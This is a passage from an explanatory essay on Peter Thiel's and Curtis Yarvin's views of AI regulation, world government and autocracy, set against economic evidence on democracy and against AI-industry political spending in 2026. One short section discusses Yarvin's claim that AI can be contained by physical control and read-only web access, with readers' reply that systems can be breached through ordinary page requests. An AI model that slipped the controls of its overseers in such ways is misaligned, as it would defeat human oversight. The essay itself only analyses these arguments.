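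Inspection would get harder over time because training an equally capable model takes less and less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from systems built between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a job that needs 64,000 chips today would need 1,000 in four years. Inspectors would start with a few enormous buildings but eventually have to check ordinary offices. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares accept this in their 2025 book, which suggests that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

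Bostrom went further in a 2019 paper, which asked what would happen if some future invention let almost anyone destroy a city. He concluded that preventing this would require worldwide governance and constant policing. He imagined everyone wearing a device that sends sound and video to a monitoring station, which matches the prison Thiel describes. Bostrom was exploring a possibility, though, and he warned that a despot could abuse such a system.

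The inspectors, or whoever commanded them, would also need advanced AI to do their work while keeping it from everyone else. If they abused their power, no one outside could stop them. Japan's shoguns are a partial precedent. They required gunsmiths to have licences and closed the country to most foreigners in the 1630s, and their dynasty lasted until the 1860s. It began to collapse when American warships arrived in 1853, but a world government would have no foreign power to threaten it.

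But hardly any government is proposing this. On 29 September 2025, the day of Thiel's "prison" remark, California's governor signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers far more but exempts military systems. Pope Leo's position is closer to what Thiel fears, because he wants stronger international institutions such as the United Nations. Yet the United Nations can't tax anyone, and any of five countries can veto its security decisions.

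Fear of nuclear weapons, Thiel's own starting point, did not lead to a world government, which weakens the reply he could make, that these are early steps and fear will push governments further. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the most dangerous nuclear work in every country, with no veto over punishments. People were as frightened of the bomb then as they have ever been, but the Soviet Union refused, and it tested its own bomb three years later. Governments later agreed on weaker controls, in the form of inspections and a treaty against spreading the weapons, but North Korea was able to leave the treaty and build them anyway.

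Rival countries can also check each other without a higher authority. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union got rid of a class of missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The United States withdrew in 2019, which shows that countries can undo such limits, though this is a serious weakness if the aim is to keep a technology under control for good.

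Thiel's objections to regulation rule out a deal like that, along with every other limit on AI, however mild. He says rules in one country would let China win the AI race, and that rules for all countries would lead to the Antichrist. The first objection is a reasonable worry about national rules, but the natural response to it is an agreement with China.

### His own technology

Thiel once took a darker view of AI. In a debate at Stanford in January 2018 with Reid Hoffman, who founded LinkedIn, he said that if cryptocurrency is libertarian then AI is communist. Cryptocurrency lets people hold and send money without a central authority, while AI gives an advantage to whoever has the most data and computers. One part of this view, the distrust of central control over money, still appears in his lectures. In Nashville he offered the audience a handful of cash and said that the Antichrist would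 want strict control over payments.

Thiel's warning about AI regulation fits badly with his other claims about AI. If AI favours central control, leaving it unregulated doesn't obviously protect liberty, and a ruler who wanted total power would have good reason to keep developing it. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, makes this objection and questions why the Antichrist would fear "the same machinery" that had made him powerful. One answer is that a ruler who is already in power may see new inventions mainly as a threat, as the shoguns did. But the Chinese government has chosen to build AI as fast as it can, and Thiel himself worried in 2020 that face recognition would help keep it in power.

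In a New York Times interview in June 2025, Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might ban further progress but keep using the surveillance software that Palantir sells to governments. Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." When Douthat asked how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule, Thiel repeated his claim that it had already submitted to "peace and safetyism" for fifty years. He did not explain in either answer what would stop a bad government from using the software. The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican* reprints part of the interview.

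Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, goes further and says that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits Thiel himself, given his extreme wealth, his influence and his technology for watching citizens. The comparison is a good joke, but selling software to a government is very different from ruling the world.

Thiel's investments are another reason for doubt. Founders Fund was an early investor in DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google later bought, and has since invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Tuddenham notes critics' complaint that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. There is some evidence against this suspicion. His hedge fund sold shares in the chipmaker Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025, according to International Business Times' *Peter Thiel Warns of Coming Antichrist in Rome Lectures*, though it bought more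 of Microsoft. And in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has a much larger stake in AI than Thiel does, called for the industry to deliberately slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Thiel's investments don't settle whether he is right, but they are a reason to check whom his argument condemns.

### Benanti's reply

The best-known religious critic of the lectures is Paolo Benanti, an Italian priest who has advised the Vatican on AI. In an essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent, published around the time Thiel spoke in Rome, he argued that Thiel describes a society unable to govern itself, where the only alternative to apocalypse is a technocratic order imposed by an elite, and democracy, meaning self-government by equal citizens, is already dead. Those passages appear in Spanish in Independent en Español's *Peter Thiel, cofundador de Palantir y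 aliado de Trump, predica*. Benanti compared Thiel's project to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026).

Thiel doesn't propose an order of that kind in the San Francisco lectures. He refused to give his audience a formula for resisting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves. He also said he feared any fusion of church and state and hoped Vance would quarrel with the pope more often. Benanti's reading better fits Thiel's 2007 essay, in which Thiel preferred secret eavesdropping to United Nations debates.

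But Benanti is right about what is missing. Thiel warns about a world government that nobody could remove, and elections are the usual protection against that. Yet elections hardly appear as a safeguard in the recorded arguments, and when Obama suggests that candidates should campaign on AI, Thiel treats the suggestion as a trick. On this account, voters who want AI rules are frightened or brainwashed, which makes it very hard to tell how a free country could ever legitimately decide to regulate anything dangerous.

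### Yarvin on AI risk

Yarvin dismissed the danger of AI in posts from the early 2020s. In the Gray Mirror post *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, he says there is no AI risk because extra intelligence becomes less and less useful, and the smartest people alive are already near the point where more would add little. For example, a person understands addition much better than a cat does, but a machine a hundred times cleverer than the person wouldn't understand it much better than the person does.

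His other argument is that people have physical power over an AI. According to *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, Yarvin thinks an AI can act only in the virtual world, while people can act in both the virtual and physical worlds and control the electricity. He compares the result to slavery, with the people as masters. He had also suggested that an AI could safely be allowed to read web pages as long as it couldn't send anything. Readers pointed out that hackers have broken into systems using only the ordinary requests that fetch a page. Yarvin conceded that he had put the case "slightly too strongly" but kept his conclusion.

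Addition is a bad example because people have already mastered it. Biologists spent fifty years trying to predict the shapes of proteins, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many of those shapes about as accurately as laboratory measurements. More intelligence could still help a lot with that problem. Even an AI no cleverer than the best scientists would matter if it worked faster and its owner could run thousands of copies.

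The physical argument depends on people keeping AI away from machines, but they have strong commercial and military reasons not to. Yarvin himself imagined giving his shareholders "invincible robot armies". Even if he is right that AI will always obey its owners, they might use it against everyone else.

### Automation and the purpose of government

By February 2026 Yarvin was impressed by AI as a tool. In an interview in London with the podcaster Peter McCormack, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that it "really works" and that he used it professionally, though not in his writing. He was more interested in how it hides the failings of government and finance. Good systems, he said, "wouldn't constantly need technological advances to bail us out", and a country should be able to have a place as nice as Edwardian London with Edwardian technology.

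This is almost the reverse of Thiel's complaint that technology has moved too slowly and that politics has turned bitter as a result. Yarvin thinks technology has improved enough to cover for bad government. His test of judging a government as if inventions had stood still is sensible, but Edwardian London is a strange benchmark for it. Charles Booth's survey of the city, finished in 1903, found about 30 percent of its people in poverty. London was also governed by an elected council and an elected Parliament, though women could not vote in parliamentary elections.

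Yarvin's comments on labour were mostly about China. He said its leaders keep exports cheap partly to keep people employed, because people without work riot and the government has to shoot them. He added that efficient technology was now making full employment difficult even there.

If that is right, Chinese workers have some protection because their rulers fear them. Residents of Yarvin's ideal state would lack that protection, since its owners would have no reason to fear them. His 2008 plan for "wards", the residents who bring in no profit, assumed at most a few thousand of them in San Francisco. AI that did most paid work could make wards of a large part of the city, and its owners would lose very little money by neglecting them.

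## Does one-person rule govern better than democracy?

Yarvin said that China's leaders keep people in work because they are afraid of riots. If rulers look after the people they fear, elections are an easy way to make every ruler afraid, since voters can remove a government without overthrowing it. Economists have spent decades comparing how countries do under democracy and autocracy. Their results support Yarvin less than his favourite examples suggest, though some autocracies do better than his opponents usually admit.

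### The case for democracy

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern reply to the idea that the most capable people should rule. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he called this idea guardianship, after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*, and treated it as democracy's most serious rival. Defenders of guardianship say that passengers don't vote on how to fly a plane, and that running a country is harder than flying one.

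Dahl answered that relying on an expert is different from surrendering control to one. A patient trusts a surgeon's skill but decides whether to have the operation, and can find another surgeon. Voters delegate to central bankers and engineers in much the same way. Under guardianship, they would permanently give up the final say on every subject.

He also doubted that anyone has the knowledge that would justify this. Most political decisions mix facts with judgements about which risks and losses are worth accepting. For example, an expert on nuclear weapons can estimate how many people a strike would kill, but that doesn't qualify the expert to decide whether to threaten one. Each expert also knows only one field, so a guardian would be an amateur on most of the questions he decided.

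Yarvin's corporate state partly avoids this objection. Its owners want profit, and a manager can clearly be better or worse at producing it. But this is only because the owners have already chosen the aim, and residents who would rather have a quiet harbour than a busy port have no say in it.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* during the Second World War, thought that "who should rule?" was the wrong question, because any answer will sometimes put bad people in charge. He asked instead how a country can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. On this view voters don't have to be wise, as long as they notice when things have gone badly. Peaceful removal is fairly recent. The political scientist Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections between 1788 and 2008, and 577 through coups.

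Without elections, a failed ruler can stay in power for a long time. An essay from the Hoover Institution cites Fidel Castro, who by then had led Cuba for four decades and ruined its economy in the process.

The economist Amartya Sen argued for democracy on the grounds that no working democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine. He thought this was because elections give a government a strong reason to prevent mass starvation, and a free press tells it early where people are going hungry. India's last great famine killed about three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. India has had droughts and crop failures since independence, but no famine on that scale. In China, perhaps 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961, after Mao Zedong forced farmers into communes. Local officials were afraid to report bad harvests, so at the height of the famine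 the government believed it had about 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

Sen's claim needs some qualification. Hunger killed people in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 under elected governments, though far fewer than in the great famines. Sen and Jean Drèze also pointed out that India did much worse than China at preventing ordinary deaths from poverty and disease. They estimated that the difference caused more deaths in India every eight years than China's famine had caused in total. Elections seem to be much better at stopping disasters that make headlines than at stopping slow ones.

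In 1788 James Madison argued for dividing power within the government, writing that putting legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny". Dividing power also lets a government make binding promises, which a ruler who judges his own cases can't do. The scholars Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave England as an example. After the revolution of 1688 Parliament took control of the crown's money, and within nine years the government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million. North and Weingast argued that lenders were willing to lend more because the king could no longer refuse to pay them back. Historians dispute how much of the change came from 1688 itself. But Yarvin's state would have the problem North and Weingast describe, because its residents would hold a contract that no court could enforce.

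### Yarvin's debates with Allen and Weyl

Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, debated Yarvin at the university's faculty club on 5 May 2025. Yarvin's publisher and a conservative student society organised the event, which drew about 110 people. According to Harvard Magazine's *Danielle Allen Debates Far-Right Blogger Curtis Yarvin* (2025), Yarvin's side changed the agreed topics a few hours beforehand. The main motion was that concentrated executive authority secures a society's stability and flourishing better than democratic institutions do.

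Allen argued that people need power over their own lives to thrive, and that autocracies throughout history "have consistently violated freedom." She also acknowledged problems with American democracy. She had started working on reform around 2009, when she began to worry that it wasn't living up to its promise, and some of her cousins had suffered from gun violence, addiction and prison. She thinks the country should repair its institutions, for example by ending party primaries. She said the question was "not whether to have democracy" but how, The New York Times' *At Harvard, a clash between democracy and monarchy* (2025) reports.

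Yarvin mostly dismissed this as "abstractions". He said her book on democracy read like "a work of Islamic history that was written by a Muslim", because she believed entirely in the system she described. He wanted to define democracy by how much power people have to choose their leaders, and said the United States fails by that measure because House members win re-election 98 percent of the time.

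Allen agreed that safe seats are a serious problem. But the figure is less damning than it seems, because members who expect to lose often retire, and a few seats can change who controls the House. Control switched parties in 2010, 2018 and 2022, and Democrats won the House back in the November 2026 midterms.

After the debate, Yarvin compared Allen to the Soviet reformers under Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought they could fix their system but watched it collapse. The comparison is weak because the Soviet Communist Party had never had to win a free election, so it had little support left once people could vote against it. Americans have made major reforms to their system several times without causing its collapse. They began electing senators directly in 1913, gave women the vote nationally in 1920 and enforced Black citizens' right to vote from 1965.

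Several people in the audience thought the speakers had talked past each other. One of Allen's students, Aidan Fitzsimons, complained that Yarvin never made a positive case for monarchy and only offered criticisms that anyone could make. Another student wished Allen had taken up Yarvin's question of whether democracy has to be liberal, asking, "Can you vote illiberally?" One answer, based on Popper's argument, is that voters can later reverse a vote for strict immigration laws or harsh prison sentences, but they may not be able to reverse a vote to close the opposition's newspapers or cancel the next election.

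*Why I Debated Curtis Yarvin at Harvard* (Allen, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, quotes Yarvin's latest book as saying that democracy ends once everyone realises that "without it, everyone can just win." It is hard to see how everyone could win, because people want opposite things on abortion, taxes and immigration. A monarch would have to disappoint some of them, and they could not hope for a different result at a later election.

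Glen Weyl, a Microsoft economist who works on digital tools for democracy, debated Yarvin in New York on 4 September 2025. According to Open to Debate's *Newsletter* (2025), the question was whether a CEO dictator should rule the United States. An anonymous summary on a discussion forum, *USA: Should it become a Monarchy?*, covers the arguments one by one but may not give either man's exact words.

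Weyl said that countries that become democratic end up about 20 percent richer, and that about three-quarters of Roman emperors died violently. He also raised the scheme to put people who can't support themselves in solitary confinement, which Yarvin defended as a way of rescuing them. The Roman figure is a little high. In a 2019 study, the engineer Joseph Saleh counted violent deaths for 43 of the 69 emperors up to the year 395, or 62 percent. Even that lower rate is a terrible record for a system whose supporters promise stability.

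Yarvin made more of a positive case in New York than he had at Harvard, mostly through examples. He said Shanghai is safer than New York, which is true. But Tokyo and Taipei are also very safe, and voters choose the government in both.

He also praised the Roman general Pompey, who cleared the Mediterranean of pirates in three months once he had absolute authority. The Roman people gave Pompey that authority by vote in 67 BC, for one task and no more than three years, and he disbanded his army when he came home from the East in 62 BC. This was delegation in Dahl's sense, and it worked well. But thirteen years later Julius Caesar refused to give up his army, which led to the end of the republic.

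An audience member asked about Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, who has locked up tens of thousands of suspected gang members. Weyl granted that the country is much safer, but warned of secret deals with the gangs. Bukele is the best recent example for Yarvin's case. The murder rate had already halved between 2015 and his election in 2019, but it then fell to a small fraction of what it had been, and he is very popular. However, his party replaced the judges of the constitutional court in 2021, and the new judges let him run again in 2024 despite a ban on consecutive terms. In 2025 the legislature removed term limits altogether. These changes may make it much harder for Salvadorans to remove a president they freely elected.

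Yarvin argued that most failed dictatorships had been destroyed as enemies of a worldwide democratic crusade led by the United States. This doesn't fit some of the worst cases. The United States supported Mobutu Sese Seko for most of the 32 years in which he ruined Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also supported Ferdinand Marcos, who left the Philippines deep in debt.

### Does democracy make countries richer?

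Weyl's 20 percent comes from the most influential study of the question, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counted 122 changes from autocracy to democracy and 71 in the other direction.

Comparing countries before and after such a change is harder than it sounds. Autocracies tend to fall during recessions, so new democracies usually start out poor and look like failures for the first few years. Acemoglu and colleagues deal with this by predicting each country's income from its income in the previous four years:

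y(c,t) = βD(c,t) + γ₁y(c,t−1) + … + γ₄y(c,t−4) + α(c) + δ(t) + error

Here y is the logarithm of income per head in country c in year t, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. α(c) covers lasting features of the country, such as its geography, and δ(t) covers events that affect every country in the same year. The coefficient of interest is β, the extra income that comes with being a democracy.

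They estimated β at 0.787 percent in the first year. The γ terms add up to 0.963, so most of each year's gain carries over into the next, and the long-run total is β/(1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years, but are about 20 percent richer after 25 years. Voters at a new democracy's first re-election will therefore have seen almost none of the benefit.

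The result depends on the assumption that countries which became democratic weren't already heading for faster growth for some other reason. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a strong assumption and test it in other ways. Democracy tends to spread in regional waves, and when they used those waves to predict which countries would change, the gain after 25 years was about 25 percent. Across the twelve versions of their main calculation, the 25-year gain ranges from about 9 to 30 percent. All twelve estimates are positive, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

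The study can't show what would happen if the United States became an autocracy. It covers 71 moves into autocracy, but none happened in a country that was nearly as rich as the United States or had been a democracy for as long.

Official statistics probably make autocracies look better than they are. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth figures reported by 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with satellite images of lights at night, which brighten as an economy grows and are hard to fake. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and the gap was larger where the government had more reason to exaggerate or fewer people able to stop it. He estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35 percent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, a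 true rate of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. After 20 years at those rates, a country would claim to be 70 percent richer when it was 49 percent richer.

The most important recent work separates kinds of autocracy. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper that they revised in January 2026, distinguish personalist autocracies, where one ruler or a small clique holds the power, from institutionalised ones, where a party, an army command or a legislature limits the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010 average growth was:

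- 2.4 percent a year in democracies;
- 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies;
- 1.37 percent in personalist autocracies.

Over fifty years, a gap of one percentage point in annual growth makes the faster-growing country about 64 percent richer. Countries under personalist rulers had less private investment and, by some measures, worse schooling and more child deaths. Investors have good reason to hold back where one man can take their property.

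When Blattman and colleagues applied Acemoglu's method to the same question, institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies on every measure they tried. Personalist autocracies did significantly worse than democracies in three of seven comparisons. In the other four, no kind of autocracy did significantly worse. But researchers don't agree on which autocracies are personalist. The six measures of personalism match each other poorly and classify even Mao differently. The finding that institutionalised autocracies do as well as democracies also relies on official growth figures, so Martinez's work suggests it may be too generous to those autocracies.

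These findings are a problem for both sides of the New York debate. Weyl treated dictatorship as a single system that fails, but autocracies with real limits on the ruler do reasonably well in much of the evidence. Yarvin wants to remove such limits, and none of these comparisons suggests that doing so would help.

### How much depends on the ruler

Yarvin thinks a good executive can transform a country, and there is evidence that rulers do matter. Their effect is hard to measure because countries often change leaders when the economy is already changing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by looking only at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 for which they could compare growth in the five years before and after.

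Growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same countries. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader who is one standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For autocrats the effect was 2.1 points, and it was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature. They found no effect for democratic leaders, but the sample included few of them, so the study could have missed a small effect.

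The effect can be large. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent a year after his death in 1976. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4 percent a year afterwards.

These results support Yarvin's belief that one person can make a large difference, but they don't show that the difference will be good. Across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was almost zero, so a successor was about as likely to be worse as better.

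Other research finds that the most successful autocrats may deserve only part of the credit for their countries' growth. In *How Often Do Dictators Have Positive Economic Effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) studied 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and looked for rulers whose countries grew unusually fast or slowly. Some autocrats will have fast growth by luck, for instance because oil prices rose. They found autocrats with fast growth only about as often as would be expected by luck, but autocrats with slow growth significantly more often than would be expected by luck. The successful autocrats had also mostly taken over economies that were already growing well.

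### Singapore, Dubai and the next autocrat

At the New York debate, Yarvin pointed to Singapore, Dubai, Hong Kong and China under Deng Xiaoping to support his case, according to The Elysian's *So, America wants a dictator*. The Elysian replies that these are four of 91 autocracies. A 2019 paper by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski asks why the fastest-growing countries are autocracies. Part of the explanation must be that poor countries can grow quickly by copying richer ones, and that most poor countries were autocracies for most of the last century. Another part is that autocracies vary so much in how fast they grow.

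An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose there are five democracies and five autocracies, and everyone in them starts with an income of $10,000 a year. This is what they have after 25 years:

| | Democracies: yearly growth | Income after 25 years | Autocracies: yearly growth | Income after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3% | $20,900 | 7% | $54,300 |
| Next | 2% | $16,400 | 3% | $20,900 |
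| Middle | 2% | $16,400 | 1% | $12,800 |
| Next | 2% | $16,400 | −1% | $7,800 |
| Worst | 1% | $12,800 | −3% | $4,700 |
| Average | 2% | $16,600 | 1.4% | $20,100 |

The fastest-growing country is an autocracy, but so are the two that got poorer. A country that became an autocracy couldn't choose its row, and in three of the five rows its people would end up poorer than in a typical democracy. Prospect reports that the economist Dani Rodrik compares autocracy to a very risky bet, in which a country might get Lee Kuan Yew, the founder of modern Singapore, or Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe.

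In the last row of the table, however, the autocracies have the higher average income, because one enormous success outweighs the failures. An investor with shares in all five would benefit from that higher average. Yarvin's shareholders would be in a similar position, since they could spread their money over many small states. Each resident lives in only one state and can't spread the risk, so the shareholders could rationally prefer a ruler who takes more risks than the residents would want.

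Singapore is also a poor example of one-person rule. Blattman and colleagues class it as an institutionalised autocracy, because the People's Action Party has governed since 1959 through a parliament and regular elections. The party dominates these elections but still has to win them, and it has replaced its prime minister three times without a crisis. The country kept British-style courts, and until 1994 some cases could be appealed to judges in London. The Elysian's *Democracy could be incredibly efficient* describes how the government constantly surveys people about its services and acts on the answers. Yarvin's Delegate might run similar surveys, but he would face no elections that pushed him to act on the results.

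Dubai fits Yarvin's theory much better. About nine in ten residents are foreigners who have no vote, and many of them moved there because it is safe, efficient and has no income tax. Its rulers make money by attracting people, as he would expect. But Dubai isn't sovereign. It belongs to the United Arab Emirates, and in December 2009 its oil-rich neighbour Abu Dhabi gave it $10 billion to help pay its debts. Its foreign residents also have other countries to go back to. The ruler's daughter, Princess Latifa, had no other country to return to when she tried to escape by yacht in 2018. Armed men seized her off the coast of India, and a judge in London later found that her father had ordered it.

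In China, the same party and kind of government produced both Mao and Deng, so anyone who recommends that system because of Deng also has to accept the risk of a leader like Mao.

Taiwan and South Korea grew fastest under autocratic governments, which supports Yarvin's case, but both then became democracies. *What Happens to Economic Growth When High-Growth Autocracies Become Democracies?* (2016) looked at 13 fast-growing autocracies that made this change, and South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Lesotho all kept growing well. Weyl prefers Taiwan to Singapore as a model. Taiwan's income per head is more than twice China's, and its government has used online discussion to find areas of agreement on subjects such as how to regulate Uber. Ministers could ignore the results, so this is a modest improvement on ordinary consultation, but it shows that a democracy can get better at consulting its citizens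 without giving anyone more power.

### How autocrats lose power

A system that depends so heavily on its ruler needs a reliable way to replace a bad one. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. People in their own government removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

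This affects how autocrats govern long before they fall. A ruler whose main danger comes from capable colleagues has a reason to appoint loyal people instead of able ones, and those people have a reason to tell him only what he wants to hear. Blattman and colleagues mention both problems as possible causes of slow growth under personalist rulers. Fortune 500 chief executives don't expect their subordinates to kill them, so they lack this reason to choose loyalty over ability.

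Yarvin would say that these were gangsters, and that kings with a clear law of succession are safer. Some evidence supports him. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that in European monarchies between 1000 and 1800, rivals overthrew kings less often where the eldest son inherited. A known heir gives ambitious nobles a reason to wait, much as the next election does for a losing party. But a succession rule doesn't help remove a bad king who lives to be eighty, and Yarvin himself rejected hereditary rule because heirs can be incompetent.

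Yarvin's shareholders were supposed to solve both problems by dismissing a bad executive on demand. If that worked, his state would probably count as an institutionalised autocracy, the kind that performs about as well as democracies. But nobody has tried it, so there is no data on whether armed subordinates would obey a vote of distant investors. The arrangement would be under heavy pressure, judging by the 68 percent of Svolik's autocrats who fell to insiders. Since 2022 Yarvin has recommended a president who runs everything from the Oval Office and ignores Congress and the courts. That looks much more like a personalist autocracy, a type of government on which there is plenty of data.

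Even perfect growth figures couldn't settle the argument, because people want more from a government than growth. In June 1987, huge crowds in South Korea demanded the right to elect their president directly, although the economy grew by more than 10 percent that year, and their military rulers gave in. Singapore's voters seem content with a more limited choice. In May 2025, about two-thirds of them voted for the party that had governed for 66 years.

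## Do technology elites seek political power?

The evidence on growth gives little reason to hand a country to one executive, but technology founders could gain power without winning that argument. Thiel has paid for campaigns, Musk has worked in the White House, and both founded companies that the American government relies on. Critics often treat all of this as a single bid for control. It is more useful to separate four ways of seeking political power:

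- holding office, by election or appointment;
- choosing who holds office, mostly by paying for campaigns;
- shaping the rules that affect one's own business;
- controlling a service that the state can't easily do without.

Nearly every large industry tries to shape the rules that govern it, so the fact that technology founders do too is weak evidence that they seek political power. Controlling an essential service is rarer, and it worries critics more because voters can't remove whoever controls it.

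### Holding office

Technology founders and investors rarely win elections. Blake Masters lost a Senate race in 2022 and a Republican primary for a House seat in 2024. Vivek Ramaswamy, who made his fortune in biotechnology, lost the race for governor of Ohio in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

Technology elites have done much better by appointment than by election. Musk, who spent months at DOGE, is the best-known example, but Trump's second administration also appointed several people from Thiel's circle. David Sacks, a former senior PayPal executive who wrote a book with Thiel in the 1990s, became the White House "AI czar". Michael Kratsios, once Thiel's chief of staff, took charge of White House science policy. Jim O'Neill, who had run Thiel's foundation, became deputy health secretary, and Ken Howery, a co-founder of PayPal and Founders Fund, became ambassador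 to Denmark. Scott Kupor, the personnel director who announced the end of DOGE, came from Andreessen Horowitz.

That is a large presence for one group of friends and colleagues, and some conservatives dislike it. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who called Sacks "a representative of Big Tech" whose interests don't match those of Trump's voters. But Wall Street has had a similar presence in government. Three Treasury secretaries between 1995 and 2021 had been senior figures at Goldman Sachs.

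Appointees also depend on the president. Musk wanted Jared Isaacman, a businessman who had paid SpaceX to fly him into orbit, to run NASA. Musk had spent more than anyone else to elect Trump, but Trump withdrew Isaacman's nomination at the end of May 2025, just as Musk was leaving the government. Trump nominated Isaacman again that November, after he and Musk had begun to make up, and the Senate confirmed him in December.

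### Choosing who holds office

American law limits how much one person can give to a candidate, but not how much they can give to a super PAC, a campaign group that may spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidate.

In the 2022 elections Thiel gave about $15 million to a super PAC backing JD Vance and about as much to one backing Masters. He had taken Vance to meet Trump in early 2021, which probably mattered just as much. Vance was well behind in a crowded Republican primary until Trump endorsed him, and he won it with 32 percent of the vote. Vance is the clearest case of a technology investor helping an ally into high office, but Masters lost the general election despite similar funding and the same endorsement.

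Thiel did not donate to the 2024 campaign. In early 2025 he gave about $850,000 to a fund for House Republicans. At the end of that year he gave $3 million to a business group fighting a proposed one-time tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, so the larger gift was to protect fortunes like his own.

Musk spent about $290 million in 2024, mostly to elect Trump. It is hard to know how much this helped. Trump won every closely contested state, but voters moved toward him more sharply in New York and New Jersey, which neither side seriously contested. The Straits Times counted more than $445 million in donations from Musk in the 2026 elections, including $205 million for the Texas Senate race, where his candidate, Ken Paxton, lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put all his Texas spending at about $224 million and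 note that Democrats won nearly every statewide race there.

In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million to remove Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, from the Senate, and he lost. In 2026 he ran again, the industry spent $64 million against him, and he won. The results probably differed because voters in 2026 were angry about the cost of living and a war with Iran. Such spending seems to help a candidate much more when voters are already leaning that way.

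### The AI industry's campaign groups

Two networks spent heavily on AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* names the group's funders as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it, and the AI company Anthropic gave it $40 million.

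Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method of raising a very large sum and spending it against a candidate as a warning to others. It chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose bill required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Fortune (2026) put the two sides' spending on that race at $27 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, whom neither side had spent much to elect, told both companies on election night that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you".

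The industry has called this a success, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though more was spent for him than against him, so the attack may not have caused his defeat. Weigel noted in November 2025 that Bores had been far from the front of the race until the industry singled him out.

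These were the results in November, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided when NDTV Profit counted:

| Donor or group | Spending in the 2026 elections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Lost the Texas Senate race, his biggest bet |
| Cryptocurrency industry | $166 million | Failed to stop Sherrod Brown in Ohio |
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
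| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won, many in safe seats |

The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, that the industry's groups had been "falling flat" while the safety groups "won big". He said Leading the Future had lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. That count is too low, since the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists two more defeats, in North Carolina and Montana, but these support his general verdict.

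Leading the Future's 41 winners are not evidence of power over voters, because sitting House members usually win re-election and a group can win often by backing people who would have won anyway. Backing them may still be a sensible way to buy goodwill in Congress. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), drawing on an analysis in The Intercept, reports that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

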